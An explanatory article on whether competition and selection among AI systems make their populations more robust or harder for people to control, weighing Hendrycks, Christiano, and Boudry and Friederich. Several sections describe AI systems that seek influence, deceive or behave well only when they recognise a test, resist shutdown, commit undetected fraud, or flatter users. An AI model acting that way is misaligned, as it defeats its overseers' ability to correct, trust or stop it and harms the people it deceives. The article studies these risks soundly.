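# Competing AI systems under selection pressure, and whether their populations become more robust or harder to control

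## What does it mean for AI systems to evolve?

A population evolves by natural selection when some members leave more copies of themselves than others, and the copies inherit the traits that made the difference. Charles Darwin proposed the idea for plants and animals, but it does not depend on genes or on life. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software that people copy, alter and discard. Developers decide which versions to build on, customers decide which to pay for, and rival firms imitate the ones that sell. Over many such decisions, a population of competing AI systems can change in a direction that nobody chose.

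Researchers disagree about where that would lead. Some expect competition to produce systems that people cannot control. Others expect the systems to stay controllable, because people choose what to copy, because AI systems depend on people, or because rival systems limit one another. The evidence on both sides is new, and much of it consists of small experiments and unreviewed mathematical models from 2025 and 2026, and disputed analogies from biology.

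### An old idea

In June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. It already contained both sides of the present dispute. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, and suggested that their "subservience to the use of man" played the role of natural selection. For example, watches might replace clocks, which would then go extinct like the early reptiles. He also noticed that machines cannot reproduce without people, and thought it reasonable to suppose that they would therefore treat us kindly. He still expected them to become supreme, and ended the letter, in a tone between satire and alarm, by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

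In *Artificial Life* (1990, published as a book chapter in 1991), Farmer and Belin predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms able to reproduce and evolve beyond their initial form. Their nearest existing example was the computer virus. Virus programs form a family tree with clear lineages, which are lines of systems linked by copying, each inheriting traits from an earlier one. But human programmers had made nearly all the changes, since a random change to a program almost always breaks it. Farmer and Belin thought the main obstacle to artificial evolution was finding forms stable enough to survive small alterations but variable enough to develop into something new.

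Hendrycks (2023) brought the idea back into AI safety in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that competition among companies and militaries would spread selfish AI agents and weaken human control over them.

### Three conditions

The usual test for whether a population can evolve this way comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

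1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Offspring resemble their parents in the respect that matters (heredity).
3. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation).

The second line follows a later correction to Lewontin, who originally required fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that this is too strong, because only the trait has to be heritable. If tall individuals have more children than short ones in one generation, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many children they have. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) reports that biologists and philosophers still generally accept the recipe as a fair summary and mostly argue about where random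 change fits in.

A variant is one heritable version of a system, and its fitness here means the average number of copies it leaves in the next generation. An AI system can be fit because it is useful, but also because it only looks useful or because removing it is harder than keeping it.

Lewontin's recipe is broad in two ways that matter for software. It does not specify how traits are inherited, so cultural transmission counts as well as genes. It also does not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, their proportions will still change if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith tested the limits of the recipe with a case he called culling, in which disease kills one type of individual faster than another and nobody reproduces. The mix changes, but he concluded that culling alone is only part of the evolutionary process. Similarly, a company that switches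 off its weaker AI systems and copies none of the survivors has changed its mix of systems without starting an evolutionary process.

### What an AI system passes on

"AI system" covers several things that people copy separately, and each can be the thing inherited.

The most obvious thing that can evolve in an AI system is a model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training sets. A file of weights can be copied exactly. Variation comes from fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and from merging, which combines the weights of two related models into one and is the closest thing in AI to sexual reproduction. Copies multiply when a firm runs the model on more machines or when outsiders download it. Developers can also replicate a model without its weights file through distillation, which means training a new model on the older one's outputs. Lo and Zhao (2026), in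 *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count deployment and distillation as the ways model lineages replicate, and training as the way they vary.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any user's request, is a much smaller unit. In the experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), only the system prompt passes from parent to offspring. Twenty agents, all running on the same unchanged model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer arithmetic problems for simulated money. When an agent goes bankrupt, it is replaced by one with a copy of a successful agent's prompt, which the model has been told to rewrite with variation. This bears directly on Farmer and Belin's obstacle, because a language model can vary a text without breaking it, which random edits to a program's code can almost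 never do. The experiment produced 1,751 prompts, and every agent submitted an answer in every round, though often a wrong one.

Agent code, the ordinary program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a routine to follow, is between the two in size. Programmers copy and rewrite it like any other software, increasingly with a model's help.

The loosest unit is the training recipe, meaning the network design, data and training tasks that a developer reuses for the next model. Hendrycks argues that any copying, learning or influence from earlier systems is enough for heredity, so even a model trained from scratch qualifies, because successful recipes carry over. He bases this on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes, which requires only similarity between one iteration and the next. Godfrey-Smith sets a slightly stricter condition, that offspring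 must resemble their parents more than they resemble a randomly chosen member of the earlier generation. Fine-tuned copies easily meet this condition. A model trained from scratch may not, because if every developer uses much the same data and methods, it resembles its rivals' older models about as closely as it resembles its own predecessor. Heredity through recipes is real but probably weaker than heredity through weights or prompts.

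The part of an AI system that gets copied is often different from what people judge. Philosophers of biology distinguish "interactors", which interact with the environment, from "replicators", which get copied, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* treats questions about them separately. A customer judges a running agent's weights, prompt and code together, but the prompt may be the only part that spreads afterwards.

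Copying can also be indirect. When a model attracts investment, the money funds a successor with a similar design. Traits also spread between companies when one imitates another. Hendrycks gives an example from web browsers. After Internet Explorer lost its users, Microsoft moved to Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

### Training, selection and design

Training and selection both make AI systems better at something, but they are different processes. In training, an algorithm repeatedly measures a network's errors and adjusts its weights to reduce them. Only one model is changing, and no model leaves more copies than another, so Lewontin's third condition does not apply. Selection begins when several models exist and some are copied more than others. A developer who trains ten versions, tests them and builds the next release on the best one is using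 both processes. Pilgrim and colleagues separate selection from training by keeping the weights fixed and letting only the mix of prompts change.

In practice the two affect each other, because a model's copies inherit whatever it learned in training, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscle he built at work. Farmer and Belin predicted that artificial evolution would have such a "Lamarckian" component, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire in life. They expected it to make evolutionary change extremely rapid.

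Selection can act on AI systems even though engineers design them on purpose. On Godfrey-Smith's analysis, variation need not be random for selection to operate, and he sees no theoretical line within biology between natural and artificial selection. But where variation is already aimed at a goal, selection may explain less of the result, which partly supports the objection that talk of evolution adds nothing to an account of designed systems. How much of the change in AI comes from design and how much from differences in copying is an empirical question, and the answer will vary from case to case.

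What it means for AI systems to evolve also depends on who or what does the selecting. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees with them that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay protective measures. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh call for a repeatable way to tell whether a deployed system contains a working evolutionary loop. No agreed test of that kind exists, which is one reason the two sides can disagree about the same systems.

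Selection does not require the systems to want anything. Lewontin described laboratory work on bare RNA molecules in a solution that supplied their building blocks and a copying enzyme. When the experimenters added a chemical that hinders copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant therefore takes over when the chemical is present but has no advantage otherwise. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, nobody tells the agents how the market pays, and they have no memory and receive no feedback, so they cannot scheme to survive. Their populations still moved in opposite directions under two payment rules. Hendrycks likewise uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, with or without intent.

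### How fast a variant takes over

The arithmetic for two variants is short. Suppose that variant A leaves *w* times as many copies per generation as variant B. If *p* is A's share of the population, the ratio of A to B is *p*/(1 − *p*), and that ratio grows by a factor of *w* each generation:

pₜ / (1 − pₜ) = [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] × wᵗ

Here p₀ is A's share at the start and pₜ is its share after *t* generations. Population size cancels out, so the result is the same whether the population grows, shrinks or stays level.

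Suppose A leaves 10% more copies than B, so that *w* = 1.1, and starts at 1% of the population. For A to reach 99%, its ratio to B must rise from 1 to 99 to 99 to 1, a 9,801-fold increase. This takes ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 96 generations. The change is hard to see at first. A has only about 10% of the population after 25 generations, and it reaches half at around generation 48. With an advantage of 1%, the same takeover needs about 920 generations, and a variant that leaves twice as many copies needs between 13 and 14.

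The equation assumes a constant advantage, faithful copying and a population large enough for luck to even out. The last assumption fails in small populations. In a comparison condition, Pilgrim and colleagues removed and copied agents at random, and after 25 rounds an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding agents still had descendants. A lineage can spread through luck alone, so a variant's success does not by itself prove that selection favoured it.

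How long 96 generations take depends on what counts as a generation. For a developer's main models, a generation might be the step from one release to the next, and at one release a year the takeover would take most of a century. For a prompt that a company rewrites every night from the best of the day's versions, it would take a little over three months. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters, not the number of years, and he imagines AI generations passing in minutes. Copying can be that fast, but selection also takes time, and the slower of the two limits how quickly generations pass. A customer, for example, may take weeks to notice that one system does better than another.

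Populations often have no common generation. Godfrey-Smith notes that the idea of a generation fits annual plants, which breed in step, but fits people badly. In his example, individuals of two types each split into two offspring, one type after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, yet the first type spreads because it grows by a factor of 2 a day and the second by √2, about 1.41. AI systems are more like this example than like annual plants, since some are replaced weekly and others stay in service for years. A variant can gain ground because its developers issue new versions sooner. Even in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, which run in rounds, a round is not a generation. Bankruptcies averaged 0.74 per round in the market that rewarded accuracy and 1.99 in the one that charged for output. Over 25 rounds, that is enough to replace the whole population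 roughly once in the first market and two and a half times in the second.

### Three meanings of "robust"

The question of whether competition makes AI populations more robust or harder to control involves three properties that can change independently, so it has more than two possible answers.

Task robustness is a system's ability to keep doing its job well when conditions, inputs or opponents change. For example, a spam filter is robust if it still works after spammers change their wording. Persistence is a population's ability to survive shocks and attempts to remove or restrict it. Human control is people's ability to decide which AI systems run and get copied, and to correct or stop them.

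A system can be excellent at its task even if its population is poor at persisting. Lo and Zhao point out that instances of one lineage may share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can affect all of them at once, however well each was working. Conversely, a program that does nothing useful can spread widely. The virus that spread across the ARPA computer network in 1988 brought computing to a standstill at many universities and national laboratories. Farmer and Belin mention viruses of the time that altered themselves in ways that made them hard to detect and remove, so they persisted by becoming harder to control.

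A population can persist and still be under human control. Seed stocks and widely used software last because people want them to and keep restoring them, and people can stop doing so whenever they choose. Hendrycks argues that a varied population of AI agents will be "more adaptable and resilient", much as a farmer who plants several strains is less likely to lose the whole field to one disease. This claim is about persistence, and leaves open whether any of the agents does its work better and whether the population could survive a decision by people to shut it down.

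## Why would competition favour AI systems that are hard to control?

Hendrycks gives the fullest version of the argument that competition will weaken human control of AI. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and people will gradually lose the ability to direct or stop them.

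He thinks Lewontin's conditions already guarantee some selection among AI systems, so only its intensity is uncertain. He expects it to be intense if systems adapt quickly, if many different ones exist, or if companies and countries compete hard. His conclusion is about the whole population, so it can hold even if a few developers are careful. Their systems will lose ground if other developers build less scrupulous ones that win more business. He accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent this by removing the competition, but calls coordination on that scale unprecedented.

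### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks uses "selfish" as evolutionary biologists do, without implying intent. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread regardless of what the lion intends.

He applies the word "selfish" broadly to AI. His examples include a chatbot that imitates a dead relative, so that its owner cannot bear to delete it, and a system that helps engineers build a more capable model that they understand less well. He also counts a system that automates a job and leaves the worker unemployed, even if it has no concept of a human being, and a system that is generous to other AI systems but not to people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense.

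A definition this broad makes the premise about selfishness easy to defend. Any labour-saving product that sells well would count as selfish, including the spreadsheet, which put many bookkeepers out of work without threatening human control. The alarming conclusion depends on a narrower claim, that competition rewards systems that deceive people, gather power or resist being switched off. This claim therefore needs a separate argument, which Hendrycks makes mostly through scenarios. He says that selfishness does not always lead to these traits. An agent that hoards power may spread less than one that uses its resources to copy itself.

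### From rivalry to loss of control

In one of his scenarios, a company has an AI system write targeted advertisements from detailed human instructions, and employees check the results. After a year without mistakes, the checking looks like a waste of money, and the company simply tells the system to produce a new campaign based on past successes. The system does open-ended work better with more freedom, so the company gives it access to bank accounts, authority over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. A competitor that keeps people in charge of each step is slower and pays more in wages. It either copies the arrangement or shrinks, so AI systems come to run companies without anyone deciding that they should.

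Hendrycks compares an agent whose company tells it never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The two behave identically most of the time, but the second has all the first one's options and a few more, so it earns more when an undetected crime would be profitable. Its owner grows, other firms imitate that owner, and the looser instruction spreads.

How far fraud spreads depends on enforcement. Suppose a fraud brings in 10 if nobody notices and costs 100 in fines and lost business if somebody does. Fraud then pays on average only if the chance of detection is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Above that, the same competition favours the law-abiding agent. Hendrycks expects advanced systems to be good at avoiding detection, which would strengthen his case, but whether selection favours fraud still depends on the chance of detection, which regulators and customers can change.

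His argument about shutdown does not depend on crime or cunning. Suppose a company has one AI system that is easy to switch off and another so entangled with daily operations that removing it would stop the business for a week. When budgets tighten, managers will remove the easy one. Across thousands of companies, the surviving systems will be, on average, harder to remove. This is the most convincing step in the argument, because it already happens with old payroll and banking software. But old software is mostly just expensive to remove. It does not act to prevent its removal, and a company willing to pay can still replace it.

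The pressure could be stronger between countries. Hendrycks imagines leaders at war who see a 10% chance of losing control if they give their AI weapons more autonomy, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they refuse while the enemy does not. If autonomy guarantees that they avoid defeat as long as they keep control, granting it minimises expected harm when losing control is less than ten times as bad as losing the war. If autonomy gives them only an even chance of avoiding defeat, the threshold drops to 5.5 times. Losing control could mean human extinction, which most people would consider far more than ten times as bad as losing a war. Leaders would therefore grant autonomy on this reasoning only if they regarded defeat as almost as bad as extinction, and Hendrycks points out that people fighting wars often do.

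### Influence-seeking patterns

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a related process four years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He was concerned that once "influence-seeking" patterns, which try to expand their own influence, exist in a large system, they tend to gain influence unless something suppresses them. His everyday examples of such patterns are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

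Machine learning could produce AI systems that are hard to control. Training searches through a vast number of policies, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps the ones that score well. If one of these policies understands the world well and wants influence, it will try to score well, because scoring well gets it deployed and deployment gives it influence. Another policy might score just as well because it wants what its developers want. The developers see the same score from both, so they cannot tell which one they have.

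Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies, but he thought it very plausible that they would appear by default. A policy with almost any goal has a reason to seek influence, whereas the goal that developers intended is a narrow target. However, training changes successful policies gradually, so it might settle on one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. His argument rests on reasoning about what training rewards, not on experiments.

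He expected influence-seeking to be very hard to remove once established. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence. Careless testing can make this worse, because an influence-seeker will study the test. To suppress such systems, people or their tools must understand more than the systems do, and if the tools are also AI, they face the same pressure. For a long time the systems might seem to be a success, providing useful services and sensible advice. The danger comes when so much depends on automation that people could not recover if many systems failed together. Behaving well is then no longer the best way for an influence-seeker to keep its influence, and a war or a serious cyberattack could set off such a failure.

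Christiano describes policies that seek influence, while the systems Hendrycks describes need not have any goals. Christiano's process can also occur within a single training run at one company, without any system being copied more than another. Removing competition between firms would weaken the pressure Hendrycks describes but might not affect the problem Christiano describes. Christiano even lists competition among the things that can restrain influence-seekers.

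### Who is doing the selecting?

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may dominate even though people choose which AI systems to build and buy, because competition largely determines those choices. If a company would lose customers to rivals by not using the most profitable system, its manager has little real freedom to choose another. Hendrycks therefore does not separate artificial from natural selection, and says that on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

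This reply strengthens the first premise but weakens the second. If natural selection includes every purchase in a competitive market, then it does dominate AI development. But his examples of selfishness are lions, cuckoos and parasites, which nobody chose the way buyers choose products, so a trait that helps a cuckoo may ruin a product. Maarten Boudry argues more generally in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that selection can act on AI systems without making them selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on which traits it rewards.

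Hendrycks also describes a history in which AI developers gave up some understanding of their systems at each stage in exchange for performance. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue, which examined more than 200 million moves a second, beat the world champion using explicit rules that its engineers could read. Two decades later AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing itself, played better, but people found its methods much harder to inspect. Large language models then acquired abilities that their makers had neither planned nor predicted. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

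The trend towards opaque systems supports the idea that competition can erode something people value. But buyers and developers preferred capable systems, and the method that made systems capable also made them opaque. The trend does not show that anyone preferred opacity itself. Capability and opacity are correlated traits, which means that selecting for one also changes the other. If opacity is a side effect, a technique that makes capable networks readable would remove it without making them less competitive. But if concealment itself attracted customers, competition would favour systems that did not use the technique.

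### Does selection favour selfishness?

Natural selection has also produced much cooperation, from vampire bats that share blood with hungry neighbours to worker bees that die defending the hive. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for this and argues that none of them would lead AI systems to cooperate with people.

Reciprocity, in which one party helps another and expects help in return, works only while both have something to offer. He thinks AI systems might cooperate with people while their abilities are roughly equal to ours, and after that would treat us much as we treat ravens. This forecast is more about whether AI systems depend on people than about evolution, and it does not hold while they need people for electricity, chips, money or permission to operate.

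Kinship is another possible reason for AI systems to help people. Under Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help relatives spreads when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of helper and recipient, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the helper. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion fits the correct version. If *r* between an AI system and a person is close to zero, no realistic benefit is large enough for the rule to favour helping. He expects the rule to make AI systems favour one another instead. His focus on information complicates this a little, since language models learn from text that people wrote and carry a good deal of human culture, but nobody has shown that this kind of similarity would favour helping in the way kinship does.

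Competition between groups can also reward cooperation inside each group. Hendrycks argues, however, that a group made up only of AI systems would outcompete a group of AI systems and people once the people no longer contribute anything, and that competition between groups makes them hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop and attack their neighbours.

The last possibility is that more intelligent systems will be more moral. For this to protect people, he says, reason must be able to discover moral truths, those truths must be good for us, and AI systems must act on them. He grants that all three conditions may hold, but would not bet humanity's future on it.

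Most of his replies assume that AI systems will become so capable that people have nothing left to contribute. Until then, ordinary incentives to cooperate still apply, as he concedes in the case of reciprocity. His argument is therefore stronger for that distant stage than for the period before it, which leaves room for people to shape the systems before they become independent.

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a related complaint soon after the paper appeared, in a Marginal Revolution post titled *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He wrote that biology and economics have many formal models of competition, and asked why an argument with such extreme conclusions didn't include one. He wanted the model to include two assumptions, one of which was that people will, at least early on, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they moved from GPT-3.5 to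 GPT-4. Some users may want ruthless agents, but he doubted that many do, since few people try to hire ruthless employees.

The other assumption is that people can use incentives. In what economists call a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) wants work done and another (the agent) does it, perhaps with different aims. If the agent does not mind risk, the principal can in theory make it bear all the gains and losses from its work, and it will then work exactly as hard as the principal wants. An agent that dislikes risk will do too little under the best available contract, but Cowen noted that it often still does a fair amount. People would stop investing in AI systems that did nothing useful, which is itself a selection pressure.

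Cowen's complaint does not show that Hendrycks is wrong. It assumes that the agent values what a contract offers and that the principal can observe the results. Both assumptions could fail, and Hendrycks expects deception to undermine the second. But Cowen is right that a model is missing. Hendrycks describes forces that push towards selfishness and forces that push against it, and without a model he cannot say which are stronger. Lo and Zhao's 2026 model of human-AI coevolution is one later attempt to find out.

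### Selection for pleasing people

Cowen left open what AI systems that evolve to please us would be like over time. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) is confident that selection makes AI the opposite of selfish. He calls it "submissive, or *sycophantic*", where sycophantic means that it flatters users and tells them what they want to hear. Organisms became selfish, he argues, because they had to maintain themselves and compete for resources, and only those that managed it left descendants. Language models have no such history. They produce output for other people's purposes, and developers and users keep them because they are useful.

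The paper is an unreviewed preprint that argues from theory and other people's work. Part of Heylighen's case is that a current language model is inactive between prompts and has nothing of its own to protect. This describes a chatbot well, but an agent that pursues a task for days, keeps records and spends money has more to lose from an interruption. His point about selection is stronger, but it holds only in what Müller and colleagues call a breeder scenario, where people's satisfaction decides what gets copied, so it offers little evidence about systems that spread without anyone's approval.

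Hendrycks and Heylighen both expect selection to favour sycophantic systems, which tell users what they want to hear. Hendrycks explains that people train models by rewarding answers that seem right to them. When a model knows more than the person judging it, the judge sometimes rewards a familiar falsehood over a truth they don't recognise. Hendrycks lists sycophancy among the dangers of AI, while Heylighen cites it as evidence that AI will not seek to dominate us. Both can be right, because a system can please people without being under their control.

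Submissive AI systems are easier to control in one respect. They stop when their users tell them to, so a population of them is far easier to govern than one that resists. But human control also includes correcting systems, and people can correct only the faults they know about. If a system leaves out unwelcome information, including information about its own mistakes, its users stay happy and uninformed, and they will go on approving and copying it.

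AI systems that please their users may also make people less willing to use the control they have. Hendrycks mentions Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, and expects people who rely on AI for love or friendship to oppose switching it off even when it becomes dangerous. Heylighen worries that sycophancy can harm users, and cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people with delusions or suicidal thoughts.

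An agent that breaks the law without getting caught may be perfectly obedient to its owner, even though regulators, competitors and the people it defrauds have no control over it. A market full of obedient agents could still be ungovernable in this sense, because each agent would serve its owner's wishes at everyone else's expense.

What pleases people in the short run may not be what they want on reflection. Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure, such as improving people's reported satisfaction with life, from goals that are hard to measure, such as actually helping them live well. Trial and error works on easily measured goals because each attempt produces a number to improve. Selection by user ratings or subscriptions is this kind of trial and error, so it should produce systems that people like, and only indirectly systems that are good for them or that they could bring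 themselves to give up.

### Races between developers

Hendrycks assumes that competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety. Two mathematical models describe when it does and show how the pressure changes with the number of competitors. Both model competition between developers, not between AI systems, so they supply only part of what Cowen asked for.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams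 do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore holds back only if

*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

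and the leader, who wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, chooses exactly that level, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With full enmity, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead.

Adding competitors shrinks the leading team's average lead. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). With full enmity, the chance of disaster is then 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance to about 42%. If capability instead ranges from 0 to 4, so that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, the chance with full enmity falls to 23% with two teams and 45% with five. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they illustrate how extra teams and greater hostility make the race more dangerous. Armstrong,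 Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger, because a team that can see how far behind it is knows how much safety it must give up to win.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) replaces calculating teams with an evolving population of developers that imitate whoever is doing well. In each race, a developer either follows safety precautions or skips them, which makes it *s* times as fast but adds a probability *p* of a setback in which it loses everything. When the prize is large and close, two careful developers share it, but a reckless developer beats a careful one to it unless a setback occurs.

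Developers as a group earn more if everyone is careful when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, but carefulness spreads by imitation only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), because a careful developer gets nothing when it meets a reckless one. If skipping precautions makes development one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, recklessness spreads although everyone would do better without it, so regulation helps. Below 33%, the group gains from speed, and compulsory precautions would leave developers worse off. Above 78%, developers learn to be careful without regulation. The same calculation for races among five developers leaves the lower threshold at 33% but raises the upper one to about 94%, so more competitors widen the range in which regulation is useful.

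Han and colleagues found conditions in which a regulator would do better to encourage risk-taking than to restrain it when the prize is far off, and they warn against applying the same rules to every level of risk and timescale. This conclusion depends on whose losses are counted. In the basic version of their model, a setback hurts only the developer that caused it. They report similar results when setbacks hurt all the competitors, but neither version includes harm to people outside the race. Including it would increase the total harm attributed to recklessness, so regulation would become worthwhile at a level of risk below the model's 33% threshold.

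## Who decides which AI systems get copied?

Selection has produced obedient animals as well as selfish ones, because people did much of the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich centre their reply to Hendrycks on this point. They accept that AI systems may well meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but point out that sheepdogs meet them too. They argue that how a population evolves depends on who controls its reproduction, and that people still control the reproduction of AI.

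### Domesticated AI

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people decide which of them breed. Cattle easily meet this test, but house cats meet it only in part, since most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed on their own have gone feral.

Current AI systems are domesticated in this sense. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. Some developers use genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a program and keep the best ones, but people still set up these contests and decide what to do with the winners.

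Whoever controls reproduction can select for docility. Breeders of many kinds of dog favoured meek, obedient animals and killed or refused to breed those that attacked people. Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to treat systems that show signs of deceit or hunger for power in much the same way. Other things being equal, such systems would have fewer successors.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI with standard cases of Darwinian evolution on several scales that Godfrey-Smith devised. In a standard case, offspring inherit only from their parents and differ from them in small, undirected ways. AI developers often redesign a system from scratch and borrow freely from competitors, so it is hard to trace separate lines of descent. But the scale that matters most for predicting behaviour is whether an intelligent agent does the selecting. Lewontin's conditions can be met either way, so Boudry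 and Friederich think Hendrycks cannot conclude from them that machines will be selfish, because that conclusion requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners.

Domestication, as they use the word, guarantees only that somebody's wishes shape the population, not that the systems are safe. Whether everyone else benefits depends on whose wishes those are. An army that improves its AI weapons by keeping the most lethal versions controls their reproduction completely, so they count as domesticated. Some dog breeds are vicious because their owners wanted them to be, and those dogs occasionally attack their owners.

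### Can a market be a breeder?

In a market, thousands of companies and customers share the choice, and the overall result may be one that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer this concern with two industries that became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its security failures. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although early critics predicted that a rush to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Safety improved because customers, regulators and courts punished unsafe designs.

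The aviation example fits AI only in part. Airline passengers risk their own lives when they fly, so their choice of airline pushes directly towards safety. But the buyer of an AI agent that commits undetected fraud gains from the fraud, while strangers bear the loss. Customers' preferences then select for harmful agents, and only regulation or liability can reverse the pressure.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. Engineers know the main ways in which a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in too many ways to list beforehand. Large neural networks are also opaque, even to the people who build them. Boudry and Friederich reply to this second worry that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding heredity. Some experiments went badly, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, but the breeders still chose which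 plants to breed. This reply is fair as long as breeders can eventually see the traits that matter. People can discover that a potato is poisonous when somebody eats it, but they may miss a dangerous trait in an AI system if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

Such a system would need situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how people train and select it. Boudry and Friederich object that a system which fakes docility to protect itself is already selfish, so the scenario cannot explain how selection made it selfish. For the process to be Darwinian, systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

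Boudry and Friederich's objection rebuts Hendrycks's argument but not that of Christiano, who thought that training alone might produce an influence-seeking policy. If it did, the people choosing which systems to copy could not tell them apart, so controlling the copying would no longer protect them. Boudry and Friederich exclude such cases because evolution would not be the cause, but admit that this would be little consolation in a catastrophe.

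### What they concede

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that copy themselves without supervision. They expect that if such systems competed for computing time and money over many generations, the systems would develop drives like an animal's, including resistance to being switched off. Someone might set up such a competition on purpose or release self-copying systems by mistake. Boudry and Friederich conclude that people must always keep control over copying.

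Boudry and Friederich also consider AI systems capable enough to direct their own evolution. These systems would plan their successors, so selection would not be blind, and they see no reason to expect it to favour selfishness as blind selection does. But dogs became docile because people wanted docile dogs, and foresight without that wish would not have produced them. An AI system with great foresight would choose successors that furthered whatever it was trying to achieve, and people would have lost control of the decision, as they would under blind selection.

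### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, and Steels is an AI researcher. Szathmáry helped develop the theory of major evolutionary transitions, the rare points at which life acquired new forms of heredity or new kinds of individual. In their abstract, as reprinted by The Living Library, they define evolvable AI as AI systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can evolve by Darwinian selection. They think it may soon emerge and could amount to another major transition.

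The breeder scenario corresponds to domestication, and AI researchers already practise it. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, for example, vary the wording of prompts and keep the versions that work best. AutoML-Zero started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. In each case, researchers decided what counted as success.

For the ecosystem scenario, the authors point to Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Self-copying programs competed in it for memory and processing time, and nobody scored them. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from nearby programs. Their hosts became resistant, parasites of the parasites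 followed, and cheats invaded groups of cooperators. These programs were far simpler than any language model, so this kind of exploitation does not require intelligence. They were also confined to a simulation that people could end at any time.

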